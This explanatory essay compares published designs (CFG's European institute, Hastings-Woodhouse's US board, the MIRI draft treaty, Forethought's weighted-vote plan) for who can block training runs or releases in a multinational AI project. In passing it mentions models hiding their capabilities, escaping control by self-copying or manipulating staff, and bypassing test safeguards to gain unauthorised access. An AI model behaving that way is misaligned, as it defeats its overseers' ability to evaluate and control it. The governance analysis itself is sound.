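# Who should be able to stop a joint AI project: independent safety boards or member states

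## What it means to block a training run or a release

A joint AI project is an organisation through which several states fund, own and govern the development of advanced AI. Suppose nine states run one, and its managers want to train a model with ten times the computing power of the last. Some engineers think the plan is safe enough. Others fear that the model will be good at breaking into computers and hiding what it does, and that the project will find this out only once the model exists. The chips are in place, and each week of waiting costs money. Someone must be able to block the training run, and the project's charter, its founding agreement, has to settle who that is and whether anyone can reverse the decision.

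The nine states and the factor of ten come from Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note with a draft treaty attached. The note defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The engineers' dispute is invented but likely, because tests of AI models cannot yet settle such disagreements. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) points out that rewording a test can change a model's score significantly, and that nobody can foresee every situation in which a system might do harm. It also notes that the UK's AI Security Institute does not treat its own tests as a certificate of safety. A worrying score is also hard to interpret, because a model that answers questions about biology cannot necessarily help a novice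 build a weapon. Whoever can block a training run or a release will therefore have to decide on incomplete evidence, probably with competent people on both sides.

### Why a state would join

A state could give up a lot by joining. Under Forethought's plan, members ban all training of frontier models (the most capable models of the day) outside the project, so a government that signs gives up the right to build its own.

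For most governments, the right to stay out of a joint project has limited value. No middle power can match American or Chinese AI by itself, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), although a group of them could keep some independence. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, says the cost of developing a frontier model is growing 3.5-fold a year. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative* also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models. A medium-sized state that stays out will most likely rent someone else's model, which CFG warns could expose it to stolen data, restricted service and poor terms of trade. Forethought warns that, at worst, countries shut out of an American AGI programme could lose all power over their own affairs.

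A small member state that helps pay for a joint AI project and promises not to start another might ask in return for blocking power, the legal authority to prevent a decision from taking effect. Without it, the other members can outvote that state every time.

The United States would bargain from a different position because it could go alone. Forethought's proposal offers it shared costs, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips. It also gives the United States 52% of the votes, because Forethought thinks a plan without American control would not be feasible. The United States therefore has reason to want fewer vetoes than the weaker members do. Forethought is tentative about its proposal, and lists slow bureaucracy and the danger of falling behind competitors among the drawbacks of an international project. It also gives a reason to think that refusals would be less damaging inside such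 a project than outside it, since a developer with no close rival can stop for a few months without losing its lead. If the project is in a race, members will see every refusal as helping their competitors.

### Scaling, internal deployment and release

A scaling decision is a decision to train a model with substantially more computing power than before. Proposals for AI treaties focus on computing power because it is measurable, and because using more of it in training tends to produce a more capable model, which may also be more dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues stress that this is an observed tendency rather than a law of nature, and better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that a given ability requires. The proposals they review also disagree about where concern should begin, with thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic),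 a ten-thousandfold difference.

A tenfold increase is large by the standards companies have set themselves. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, compared how often three developers promised to repeat their safety tests as "effective compute" grew, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more chips. OpenAI promised to retest at every doubling, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold one. A tenfold increase over its last model would take the nine-state project past OpenAI's mark three times. A charter could therefore place hold points along the run, stages fixed in advance at which work must stop until the holder of blocking power releases it, rather than rely on a single yes or no.

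A deployment decision comes later and concerns putting a trained model to use. In internal deployment, the project's own staff use the model, for example to write code or run experiments. In a release, outsiders get access, either through a service the project runs or by downloading the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The project can switch off a service, but it cannot recall weights that others have already copied.

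A power to block only the release of a model may come too late to prevent some of the harm. Hastings-Woodhouse, who writes about a project run by the US government alone, describes how thieves could steal the weights of a model in internal use, or its developers could misuse it. She adds that a sufficiently powerful model might escape control before its training is complete, by copying itself elsewhere, speeding up AI research beyond what people can follow, or manipulating the staff who supervise it.

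Parts of those scenarios have begun to look less remote. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) reproduces a statement signed in September 2026 by leaders and ministers of about twenty countries and the president of the European Commission. The signatories wrote that capable systems had recently bypassed the safeguards of their tests and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. A body that could block only a release would have had no say over a model still in testing.

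### Who could hold the power

One candidate for the power to block a training run or a release is an expert safety board, whose members are chosen for technical knowledge and take no instructions from any government or from the project's managers. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of this general kind for an American project, with binding authority over the training of new models. The other obvious candidate is the member states, the governments with seats or votes in the project's governing body. Forethought would have them vote on deployment.

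A charter could also give power to both, but the wording needs care because "both" can mean several things. The board and the governments might each have to agree before the run starts, so either could stop it. The charter might divide the subjects, with experts ruling on training and governments on release. Or the governments might be able to overrule the board's refusal. For a European frontier lab, CFG instead wants one board that mixes technical and political people and makes fewer decisions by consensus. Experts on a mixed board have votes, but they may have no separate veto.

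### Advising, delaying and refusing

Words such as "oversight" and "veto" cover very different amounts of power. Suppose the expert board thinks the tenfold run is too dangerous.

An advisory board can only write an opinion. The governments must hear it, but they may start the training run the next day even if the board objects.

A board that can only delay a training run might hold it for ninety days while engineers test further. The run then begins whatever the tests found, unless someone with more authority intervenes.

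If the board can refuse a project, its refusal has no expiry date. To go ahead, the managers have to change the plan until the board accepts it or persuade the governments to use an override, a lawful decision by a political body to set the refusal aside.

The strongest blocking power is a refusal that no one can override. Even that refusal is final only under the charter, because nine governments that badly want a model can rewrite the agreement or leave it. Both options take time and are public.

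Two charters could both describe a safety board as having a veto, but the board's power to block a training run can depend on how many votes member states need to override it. If five of nine governments favoured the run from the start and five votes are enough for an override, the board's refusal only delays the run and causes some embarrassment. If an override takes eight votes, the same refusal will usually stand.

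Public proposals are often vague about this. The leaders who signed the September statement asked UN members to explore an institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds. With those powers, the institution could call a meeting about the tenfold run but could not stop the run. Even this proposal lacked the support of the largest AI powers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted the United States, China and the UK among those that had not signed by 22 September. Scholefield and colleagues would go further, with a network of national AI safety institutes that could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Such a pause would be a delay if it expired on a set date, but a refusal if it lasted until the developer produced better evidence.

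### What happens when nobody decides

A holder of blocking power may also fail to reach a decision because members abstain, fall ill or are waiting for instructions from their capitals. The charter has to specify what happens then, and there are two basic ways to do so.

Under an approval rule, work may not proceed until whoever holds the power to block it says yes. Under an objection rule, work proceeds unless they say no. Silence or deadlock therefore stops the work under the first rule but not the second. Suppose the nine governments hold this power themselves and the charter requires a simple majority of five.

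| How the nine governments respond | Approval rule (five must say yes) | Objection rule (five must say no) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 yes, 4 no | Run starts | Run starts |
| 4 yes, 5 no | Run stops | Run stops |
| 4 yes, 4 no, 1 silent | Run stops | Run starts |
| 3 yes, 1 no, 5 silent | Run stops | Run starts |

With a simple majority, the choice of rule makes no difference when all nine governments vote, but it matters when some are silent. It matters far more when the charter demands a larger majority, because a deadlock is then possible even when all nine vote. If the charter required six votes, the five governments in favour in the first row would be too few to approve the run and the four against would be too few to object to it, so the choice of rule would decide whether the run went ahead.

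Under Forethought's approval rule, a deployment needs two-thirds of the votes, which members hold in proportion to their investment, and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. With nine founders, six must agree, so any four can stop a release by not replying. The United States could do this alone, because the other members together hold only 48% of the votes.

Drafters can set the number of votes required separately from the default, which is what happens if no state acts. A rule that lets any single state block a run by objecting gives each state strong power, provided that it pays attention. The rule also needs a deadline, after which silence counts as permission, and prompt notice, so that governments learn of a run in time to object.

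The default also determines who has to persuade whom. Miotti and Wasil, whose treaty proposals Scholefield and colleagues review, want developers to supply affirmative evidence of safety, so that nobody has to prove danger first. An approval rule fits that view. The managers would present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The training run or release could not go ahead until that case convinced the holder. Under an objection rule, the doubters have to make their case before the deadline, largely from information that the managers control.

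That is an advantage of the approval rule when the danger is severe and the evidence is thin. But the rule also lets a government that wants to slow the project for commercial reasons do so by staying away, without giving a reason that others could examine. Stopping a release can also be the riskier choice, because the model waiting for approval may be a safer replacement for one already in use.

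### No working example yet

No joint project is training frontier models today. The closest thing to one is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research lab that Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. It starts with more than €1 billion, according to the French presidency's press release, *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). Private partners have committed €800 million of seed money over five years, and the participating countries plan to provide 100 million hours of GPU time a year, equal to about 11,400 GPUs running continuously. Operations are expected to start in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. EFAI's founders intend to keep supporting Europe's existing AI companies alongside it,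 so a government can take part without promising to stop frontier work elsewhere, unlike in the nine-state project.

Other recent ventures are less comparable. In February, the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) announced the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to fund one project that will train a frontier model. The Express Tribune's *Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden join France to set up international AI defense* (2026) reports on a centre for sharing best practices and anticipating advances in AI. IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) describes an initiative on AI for science and researchers' access to computing.

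Nobody has seen an expert board refuse a training run that nine governments wanted, or seen how those governments responded, so the evidence has to come from analogies. Nuclear, aviation, fisheries and food regulation offer long records of experts and governments sharing decisions about risk, but the testing methods in those fields are older and more settled than those for AI. The safety committees and trusts at AI companies deal with the right technology, but they have never had a sovereign state as an owner.

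## How published designs for joint AI projects assign the power to block

Those drafting a charter for the nine-state project can draw on four published proposals by researchers. Two describe joint AI projects in enough detail to work out who could block a training run or a release. One is for a European institute, and the other is for an American-led organisation with weighted votes. A third proposal, for a project run by the US government alone, shows what an expert board with binding powers could look like. The fourth, a draft treaty between the United States and China, shows what can happen when governments may veto the experts' decisions.

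Other proposals are vaguer about who can block a decision. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue that mid-sized economies should build frontier models together and that "collective governance" would protect their sovereignty. That could mean a veto for every member or majority voting in which the same members lose every time, and a government would want to know which before signing.

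### A European institute in which governments decide

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a plan from the think tank CFG, proposes a European AI institute named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Its first members would be EU and neighbouring states, along with the UK, Switzerland and Canada. Each country would send one political delegate to a Member Representative Board. A separate Scaling and Deployment Board would consist of independent experts, and the institute's Executive Director could not give them orders.

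The delegates approve significant decisions about scaling and "dissemination", which means giving outsiders access to models. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest weighting votes partly by investment and requiring a supermajority of the weighted votes for major decisions. They leave the exact threshold, which would be well above half, to negotiation. A training run that falls short of it would not start.

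They also suggest giving the European Commission a seat to break ties. That would help with routine business but would hardly help with a training run. If approval needs two-thirds of the votes and they split evenly, one more vote in favour still leaves the proposal far short.

Petropoulos and colleagues would put politicians in charge of a technical institute because they think AI has become so political that governments will try to steer the institute regardless of its charter. They would rather have that happen openly than create a "politically neutral face" that invites "backdoor influence". This argument has some merit, since a recorded vote at least shows which governments wanted the run. But a government could still pressure the experts in private before they give their advice.

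The same plan warns about too much politics, citing interference at the US Environmental Protection Agency and the European Innovation Council, and the risk that governments will favour projects that help their own industries. It proposes limiting delegates to high-stakes strategic questions and leaving daily work to the managers. Whether to start a tenfold training run is both a strategic and a technical question, so this division does not settle what the delegates should do when the experts object.

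The plan's wording also leaves the experts' power unclear. The delegates approve decisions "proposed by the Scaling and Deployment Board". Read literally, this means that only the experts can put a training run to a vote, so they can block it by not proposing it. Nine governments that all want the run would then have to replace the experts or change the rules. But Petropoulos and colleagues also call the board advisory and write that ultimate control would remain with member countries. If managers or governments can put the run to a vote themselves, the experts can only give an opinion.

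The experts are probably meant to advise, because the paper describes the board that way several times and the case for a power to block rests on the words "proposed by". Still, a board that wanted to refuse a run could use those words to start a dispute over drafting just when the project needed a decision. One sentence in the charter would prevent this by stating whether the delegates may vote only on a run that the experts have proposed, or on any run once they have heard the experts' opinion.

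The experts also have influence through the institute's Safety and Security Framework, which ties stricter safeguards to more dangerous abilities. They help write it, the delegates approve it, and the experts and the Director of Security share responsibility for making sure staff follow it. If the framework required training to stop at some level of ability, the experts could at least point to a rule that the governments had accepted. Petropoulos and colleagues give the experts the right to audit compliance, but no stated right to halt work if they find a breach.

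Two gaps would matter to the nine-state project. Only "significant" scaling decisions go to the delegates, and nobody has defined the word. Managers could therefore scale up a model tenfold through ten successive increases of 26%, without ever proposing a step that looked significant. Measuring each run against the last one the delegates approved would prevent this. The delegates' listed powers also leave out internal deployment, so the institute's staff could apparently start using a new model internally without a vote.

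The plan also allows members to suspend a country's voting rights or expel it for serious breaches, including "deliberate obstruction" of the institute's mission. The other members could use that phrase against a country that had voted down three training runs, so the charter should state that voting against a run is never obstruction.

The experts' role could grow over time. A Responsible Governance Plan would fix in advance which events trigger new checks. Petropoulos and colleagues give the example of a release whose stakes are high enough to need additional oversight. A charter could use such a plan to start with an advisory board and give it blocking power once models reach a certain level of ability. Governments may find that easier to accept than a board that can block from the start, but delegates would have to approve the trigger before they know which run it will stop.

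### An American project with a binding expert board

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that an act of Congress authorise a board of experts to decide whether the project may train a large model at a new level of computing power, and whether it may use that model internally for particular kinds of research.

Her suggested checkpoints for a model come before pre-training (the long first stage, in which the model learns from very large datasets), between pre-training and post-training (the later adjustments), before internal deployment, and whenever the model is about to gain access to more systems, data or computing power. At each one, work stops until the technical teams have presented a safety case and a supermajority of the board has voted to continue.

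Hastings-Woodhouse does not say how large the supermajority should be. On a five-member board, the size of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a two-thirds rule would require the teams to win four votes, so two members could block a run that the other three support. Resuming a run after a pause also takes a supermajority, so a divided board would leave the model switched off. Decisions that are easy to reverse, such as adopting a new test, would need only three votes. An order to halt a run between checkpoints is also easy to reverse, so on her principle three votes ought to be enough to stop work, while continuing it should take four. A charter should state this rule explicitly, since she leaves it implicit.

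The standard of evidence further strengthens the board, because the project has to wait if the teams cannot make a safety case because the science does not yet exist. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks watertight cases for very advanced models may be impossible by the time developers can train them, and concludes that pauses are likely. Governments that signed up to such a board would have to expect refusals as a normal part of the project.

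Other people can also stop work. Any member of the technical staff who suspects extreme and imminent danger can have the training run halted at once through a designated colleague. That person might have to justify the halt to the project's internal risk teams within the hour, and increasingly senior people must agree to extend the halt. If they cannot resolve the concern, the board decides whether to resume. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that a saboteur could abuse this power, and offers a weaker version in which staff can only request a pause. The US President could also order an immediate halt, for example during a diplomatic crisis, but she does not propose letting the President start a run that the board has refused.

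Many people can therefore stop a run, but it is mainly the board that decides whether to restart it. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) supports the use of checkpoints. It compares nuclear non-proliferation, ethics review of research on people, and export controls, and concludes that a veto must be binding and that it works at specific decision points, where control is still possible without censoring knowledge. Its claim that voluntary frameworks "consistently fail" to restrain motivated actors is sweeping for a comparison of three fields. The narrower point about timing is easier to accept, because a board can refuse a training run far more easily than it can control researchers' ideas.

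The board's remit covers only technical safety. Its members could halt a model but could not decide whether to negotiate with a rival country afterwards, or how to use AI strategically. Hastings-Woodhouse wants this limit partly to keep the board from gaining too much power. She concedes that the line between safety and strategy is blurred, because fear of a competitor can influence how much risk seems tolerable.

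All of this assumes one country, and several things change with nine.

In this design, Congress gives the board its authority and could take it away by passing another law, so elected politicians can always overrule the experts. Nine states have no common legislature, and if their charter includes no way to override the board, all nine might have to agree to amend it. An exact copy of the American board would therefore be harder to overrule in the joint project. Some governments would see that as the board's main attraction, while others would see it as a reason not to sign.

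The President's emergency halt has no obvious equivalent in a project with nine member states either. If every head of government has this power, any one of them can interrupt any run, and the project has nine vetoes in addition to the board's. If only the leader of the country with the data centres has it, the other eight depend on that leader's judgement in a crisis.

It would also be harder to limit the board to technical safety. Within one country, the board can report that a model is unsafe and leave strategy to a single government. Among nine countries, some governments will fear a rival's progress, while others would welcome a delay that helps their own companies. If only a safety finding can stop a run, governments will try to present these strategic disputes as disputes about safety. Giving governments a separate vote on release might take some of that pressure off the experts.

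### A treaty under which one state can cancel the experts' pause

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit most of what the nine-state project is meant to do. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, fear that artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, could cause human extinction. Their draft bans any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations, which is less than the roughly 3 × 10^24 used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval, and smaller ones are unrestricted.

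The draft is still useful for a joint project because it places governments above a technical body and specifies what each can do. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, decides by consensus. A Director-General under the Council runs the Coalition Technical Body, which tracks chips, monitors training and proposes changes to the rules.

Before a monitored run can start, an American and a Chinese inspector must both approve it in writing at the training site. Either can refuse or demand changes. If either doesn't respond, the run can't start, so each country has a full veto at this stage.

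During training, the technical body can order a pause if monitoring reveals worrying abilities or behaviour. The pause lasts until the body considers it safe to continue. But each member of the Council can veto the technical body's decisions, and the draft makes no exception for pauses.

Suppose both inspectors approve a run in China on Monday. On Friday the technical body finds that the model has been concealing what it can do, and orders a pause. China vetoes the order and training resumes. The United States wants the pause to stand, but the inspectors' approval was a condition for starting the run, and the draft has no provision for an inspector to withdraw it later. China could also block a new order from the Council, which would need consensus. That leaves the treaty's procedures for disputes and enforcement, which could take longer than the run. The United States therefore has a reliable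 way to block the run only before it starts, when there is much less evidence of danger.

Urgent rule changes have a related weakness. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can change the thresholds immediately. For example, if a new training method made small models dangerous, the Director-General could lower the monitoring threshold from 10^22 to 10^21. The change would lapse after thirty days unless both countries approved it. Disagreement between the two countries therefore stops a new run but restores the looser threshold. The draft also leaves unclear whether a country could veto the change during the thirty days.

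Either country can veto an exception to the limit of 10^24, so deadlock leaves the central ban in place. The design is weak only when the experts try to interrupt something that both governments have already allowed.

Scher and colleagues defend the vetoes by arguing that the United States and China are the leading AI powers and no agreement can work without them. That is persuasive for two countries that distrust each other, since neither is likely to accept a technical body it cannot overrule. The arrangement gets worse as members join, because any one of them can cancel a pause. If each government independently had a 10% chance of vetoing any given pause, a two-member council would cancel 19% of pauses and a nine-member council 61%. Real governments watch one another when they decide, so these figures show only the direction of the effect. A charter for nine states could let each of them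 refuse permission for a run but require a large majority to lift the experts' pause.

### Weighted votes and the American majority

Forethought's plan, from January 2026, is the newest of the four. It proposes an organisation called "Intelsat for AGI", modelled on the international satellite body Intelsat. The nine founding members would be the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The plan has no expert safety board, and the only expert body in its draft treaty is a committee that could, if necessary, decide whether AGI has arrived.

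Votes are allocated by ownership share. The United States holds 52%, and the other eight founders hold 15% between them. Another 10% is for countries in good standing, including non-members that refrain from training frontier models, and later investors can buy the remaining 23%. A major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and six of the nine founders, so a group can block it with more than a third of the votes or with four founders. The table assumes that every share carries a vote and that the eight smaller founders hold equal amounts.

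| Group voting against | Share of votes | More than a third? | Four or more founders? | Can it block? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Any four of the other founders | About 7.5% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone except the founders | 33% | No | No | No |

In the last row, the founders together hold 67%, just above the two-thirds needed for a major decision, so they can pass one even when everyone else objects. They would fall short if they lost any one of the smaller founders.

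However, it is doubtful that every share carries a vote, because companies can buy shares under this plan but cannot vote with them. If the charter counts only voting shares, the American percentage rises as companies invest. Once non-voting shares reach 22% of the total, the United States holds 52 of the remaining 78 votes, which is exactly two-thirds. It would then meet the voting requirement without any ally's votes, and the need for six founders would be the only remaining limit on it.

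Forethought's summary of the plan includes that second requirement, but the draft treaty in the appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes. The omission is probably an oversight, since the note is explicitly a work in progress, but a government that copied the appendix into a charter could end up letting the United States make every major decision alone.

A bigger gap is that the draft treaty's list of major decisions omits starting a training run. The list includes deploying a model, releasing its weights, choosing the company that develops it and constraining the values it is trained to follow. Starting a run inside the project would therefore be an ordinary decision, which needs only a simple majority of the votes. The United States holds a majority by itself, so it could start the tenfold run even if all eight other founders opposed it. A "responsible scaling policy", which must be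 approved by two-thirds of the votes, could set hold points, but the draft does not specify who would judge whether a particular run complied with it.

Even for major decisions, a high threshold that protects safety when members vote on going ahead can make it harder to act on new evidence once a model is in use. Suppose a new test suggests that a released model can help people build weapons. Five founders, including the United States, want to withdraw it, and four want to keep it running. If members vote on withdrawing the model, the motion falls short of the threshold and the model stays in use. If they vote instead on renewing permission for it, that motion also fails, and the project has to switch the model off. Drafters can avoid the problem by giving every permission an expiry date, so that members always vote on whether to continue.

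The United States may join only if votes are weighted. According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*, the International Seabed Authority, which was set up to prevent conflict over deep-sea mining, lacked weighted voting and failed to get the United States to join. With Intelsat, the United States could have built a satellite system by itself but gave up some control for the public-relations benefits of an international organisation. A large share of the votes does not always give a member control. In ITER, an international fusion project, the EU has 45% of the votes and no other member has more than about 10%, but many issues require unanimity. Requiring unanimity in the nine-state project would give every government a veto over the tenfold run.

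Forethought's plan adds hardware controls to the voting rules. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres. This is meant to deter the United States from seizing the data centres once AGI exists. The plan does not settle whether one founder could use the switches alone. If it could, a government that had lost the vote on a training run could still stop it, and the voting rules would no longer describe who held blocking power. If the technology allows, the plan would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to agree to unlock a model. Any four founders could then keep a finished model locked, whatever their share of the votes.

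The newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, acknowledges in a footnote that the United States might reject shared kill switches. It suggests a milder arrangement in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only those. If the eight smaller founders divided half of the chips equally, each would own about 6% of the total. Destroying that many would slow a training run but might not stop it, so a small founder would again need allies.

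### The designs compared

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes an alternative to a joint project, in which one or more companies develop AGI and people and governments around the world can buy their shares. The host government, most likely the United States, could block the development or deployment of a model by law. Other governments could vote as shareholders, regulate AI products at home and, as a last resort, seize data centres on their own territory. Since Bostrom suggests capping any one country's holding, perhaps at 20%, a foreign government would usually need other shareholders' support to block a training run.

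The table compares the four designs on the decisions that the nine-state project would face.

| Design | Who can block a training run | Who can block deployment | What happens in a deadlock | Who can undo a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petropoulos and colleagues (European institute) | Governments with enough votes to prevent a supermajority; also the experts, if only they can propose a run | The same groups for a release; no stated vote on internal deployment | The run or release does not go ahead | The governments, if the experts only advise |
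| Hastings-Woodhouse (US project) | A minority of the expert board; staff and the President can order a halt | A minority of the expert board, for internal deployment | Work stays stopped | A supermajority of the board, or Congress by changing the law |
| Scher and colleagues (US–China treaty) | The United States or China before the start; the technical body can pause a run later | The draft concentrates on training | A new run does not start, but an urgent rule change lapses after 30 days | The United States or China, by vetoing the pause |
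| Forethought (weighted votes) | The United States only | The United States, or any four founders | A deployment does not go ahead; on training, the American majority prevents deadlock | For training, the United States; for deployment, two-thirds of the votes and six founders |

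## Choosing between an expert board and governments

Hastings-Woodhouse would let experts decide whether a training run goes ahead, and Forethought would leave that decision to governments. Experts are likely to understand the danger better, and they have less to gain from ignoring it. Governments answer to voters, and they control the territory, money and police needed to enforce a refusal.

### What the experts know

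The simplest argument for a board is that the evidence is hard to interpret. If a model scores badly on a hacking test, it may be unable to hack, or the testers may have failed to bring the ability out. Ministers with no technical training would struggle to tell which.

Ministers who lack expertise can hire experts. In *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, Majone (1998) doubts that ignorance is the main reason politicians hand powers to independent agencies. Politicians write very detailed tax laws, and parliamentary committees and ministries routinely pay for expert analysis. On this view, a lack of knowledge explains why governments need advice, but not why they should give up the decision.

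A joint project also has to decide who pays for the expertise to check its safety case. Maskin and Tirole point out in *The Politician and the Judge* that a single citizen is tempted to leave the hard thinking to others, because one vote hardly ever changes a policy. A government with 2% of the votes, roughly what each smaller founder would hold under Forethought's plan, is in a similar position. It would have to pay about as much as the United States for a team able to check the safety case, but the team would influence far fewer votes. Nine governments that shared a board would pay for only one team. An advisory board would bring the same saving, so this too is an argument for having experts rather than for giving them a veto.

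The experts' knowledge also has limits, so a board would sometimes be guessing. Hastings-Woodhouse reports little scientific consensus on how hard it will be to keep very powerful AI under control, and notes that new abilities can surprise even a model's developers.

### Tying the governments' hands

Majone's own explanation is credible commitment, meaning a promise that others can believe because it would be hard to break. Elected politicians struggle to make such promises because they have little reason to pursue policies that pay off only after the next election, and a new majority can undo whatever the last one promised. Handing the decision to people who do not face elections makes the promise harder to break.

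Public utilities are one of his examples. A company that has built a water or power network cannot move it elsewhere, so politicians can win votes by holding prices below the long-run cost of supply. Companies that expect this will invest too little. Nearly thirty American states set up utility commissions between 1907 and 1922, and some economic historians think the aim was to stop cities from treating investors this way.

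Once a small state has paid into a joint AI project and given up its own programme, the larger members can loosen the safety conditions, and the small state has little leverage to stop them. If an independent board can refuse unsafe runs, their promise to keep those conditions is easier to believe, and the small state has more reason to join.

Majone thinks the problem is worse between countries than within them. A government can force its own citizens, but not other governments, to follow a policy they do not trust. Countries also find it hard to check how others use technical discretion. If a treaty sets heavy fines for pollution and leaves enforcement to each member, national regulators will be tempted to go easy on domestic firms. In the nine-state project, the country that hosts the data centres could call an alarming test result minor, and the other eight would struggle to prove bad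 faith.

Governments may be able to bind themselves without a board. Bo shows in *Supermajority voting rules* that a committee can commit itself through its voting procedures and a well-chosen supermajority, while keeping some freedom to respond to surprises. If the charter requires seven of the nine governments to approve any exception to the safety conditions, an election that changes one government will rarely change the result.

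The weakness of this solution is that all nine governments may want to drop the safety conditions at the same time, for example if they learn that a rival is months away from a stronger model. Even a unanimity rule would not stop them then. Board members would be under less electoral pressure, although they live in the same countries and may fear the same rival.

Independent institutions do not always withstand political pressure. In 1990 the German chancellor Helmut Kohl imposed immediate monetary union with East Germany despite vocal opposition from the president of the Bundesbank, then one of the most independent central banks in the world. A safety board would probably withstand routine impatience well but pressure in a national emergency less well, and some governments will see an AI race as a national emergency.

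### When a risky run pays for one member

Governments may also want a dangerous training run because others would bear most of the harm. As an illustration, a run might have a 2% chance of causing 1,000 units of harm and otherwise yield 10 units of benefit.

- The expected harm is 2% × 1,000 = 20.
- The expected benefit is 98% × 10 = 9.8.
- Everyone affected, taken together, therefore loses 10.2 on average if the run goes ahead.

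A state might bear 5% of the harm but receive 20% of the benefit, perhaps because its companies would sell the model's services. Its expected harm is 5% × 20 = 1, and its expected benefit is 20% × 9.8 = 1.96. It gains about 1 by voting for a run that leaves the whole group about 10 worse off. Any state whose share of the benefit is more than roughly twice its share of the harm would also gain from such a run.

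Voting protects the group only if enough of the harm falls on the voters. If the nine members would together bear 40% of the harm and keep all the benefit, their expected harm is 8 and their expected benefit is 9.8. They could approve the run unanimously even though people in countries with no vote would bear most of the harm.

Experts on fixed salaries do not share this incentive, so a board would have less reason to approve such a run, provided its charter requires it to count harm to outsiders. But a board may refuse too often, because the public would blame its members for a disaster they had allowed, while hardly anyone would notice the benefits lost when they refused a safe model.

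### What governments can offer that a board cannot

Voters can remove a government that takes reckless decisions or blocks a useful technology for no good reason, but they cannot remove a safety board. Majone, who favours independent agencies, accepts that elected politicians can hand over their powers but not their legitimacy. He criticises the design of the European Central Bank on these grounds. With minor exceptions, politicians can change the bank's status only by amending a treaty, and every member state must agree. The bank's only formal duty to account for itself was an annual report. An AI safety board that nobody could overrule would be in much the same position.

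Majone would keep regulators independent but make them more accountable, starting with a duty to give reasons for every decision. Courts, other experts and the public can then challenge the reasoning. An AI board could give its reasons only in part, because a full explanation of why a model is dangerous might help someone misuse it.

Governments in a joint project are also less accountable than they look. Dutch voters can punish the Dutch government for supporting a reckless run, but they can't punish the American government, which could start the run alone under Forethought's plan. People outside the nine countries can't vote in any member's elections.

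Enforcement is a stronger argument for governments. A board can refuse permission, but it has no police and does not control the electricity supply. If the host government ignores the refusal, only other governments can penalize it, for example by withholding chips. A board's power to block a project therefore always depends on some government's willingness to act.

Governments also decide whether the project exists, and a country that could develop AI alone, such as the United States, may refuse to join if foreign experts can stop its work.

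### Facts and values

The last argument for governments is that experts can estimate a risk but cannot say whether it is worth taking. The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) draws a well-known version of this distinction. The US Congress requested the study to make the science behind health regulation more reliable and objective, at a time when critics were challenging federal decisions on many substances, including saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde.

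The report separates risk assessment, which means estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, from risk management, which means deciding what to do about it given the costs and society's other goals. In a joint AI project, experts might estimate that a training run has a 2% chance of causing serious harm, and governments would decide whether that risk was acceptable.

One argument for leaving the decision to governments is that it depends on values as well as facts. For someone who values the harm at 1,000 and the benefit at 10, the illustrative run is worth starting only if the chance of harm is below about 1%. For someone who values the same harm at 10,000, the limit is about 0.1%. These two people agree on every fact about the model, and no finding in computer science would show which value is right. Majone takes a similar view of regulation in general. He thinks only elected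 politicians should settle the conflict of values when an agency's decision has serious effects outside its field, such as lost jobs.

In practice, assessing a risk is hard to separate from deciding how careful to be, because assessors rarely have all the data they need. To estimate whether a chemical causes cancer in people, they may have only experiments on animals given very large doses. They then have to assume how quickly the effect shrinks at the small doses people encounter. A cautious assumption and a relaxed one can both fit the experiments and still give very different risk estimates, so choosing between them depends partly on how careful the assessors want to be.

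The National Research Council discusses these mixed scientific and policy judgements in its report and proposes uniform guidelines for drawing inferences from incomplete data. According to the report's introductory letter, the basic problem in risk assessment is missing data, and moving the work to a different organisation would not solve it. Drafters of an AI charter should take seriously that even an independent, well-staffed expert board can lack the evidence it needs.

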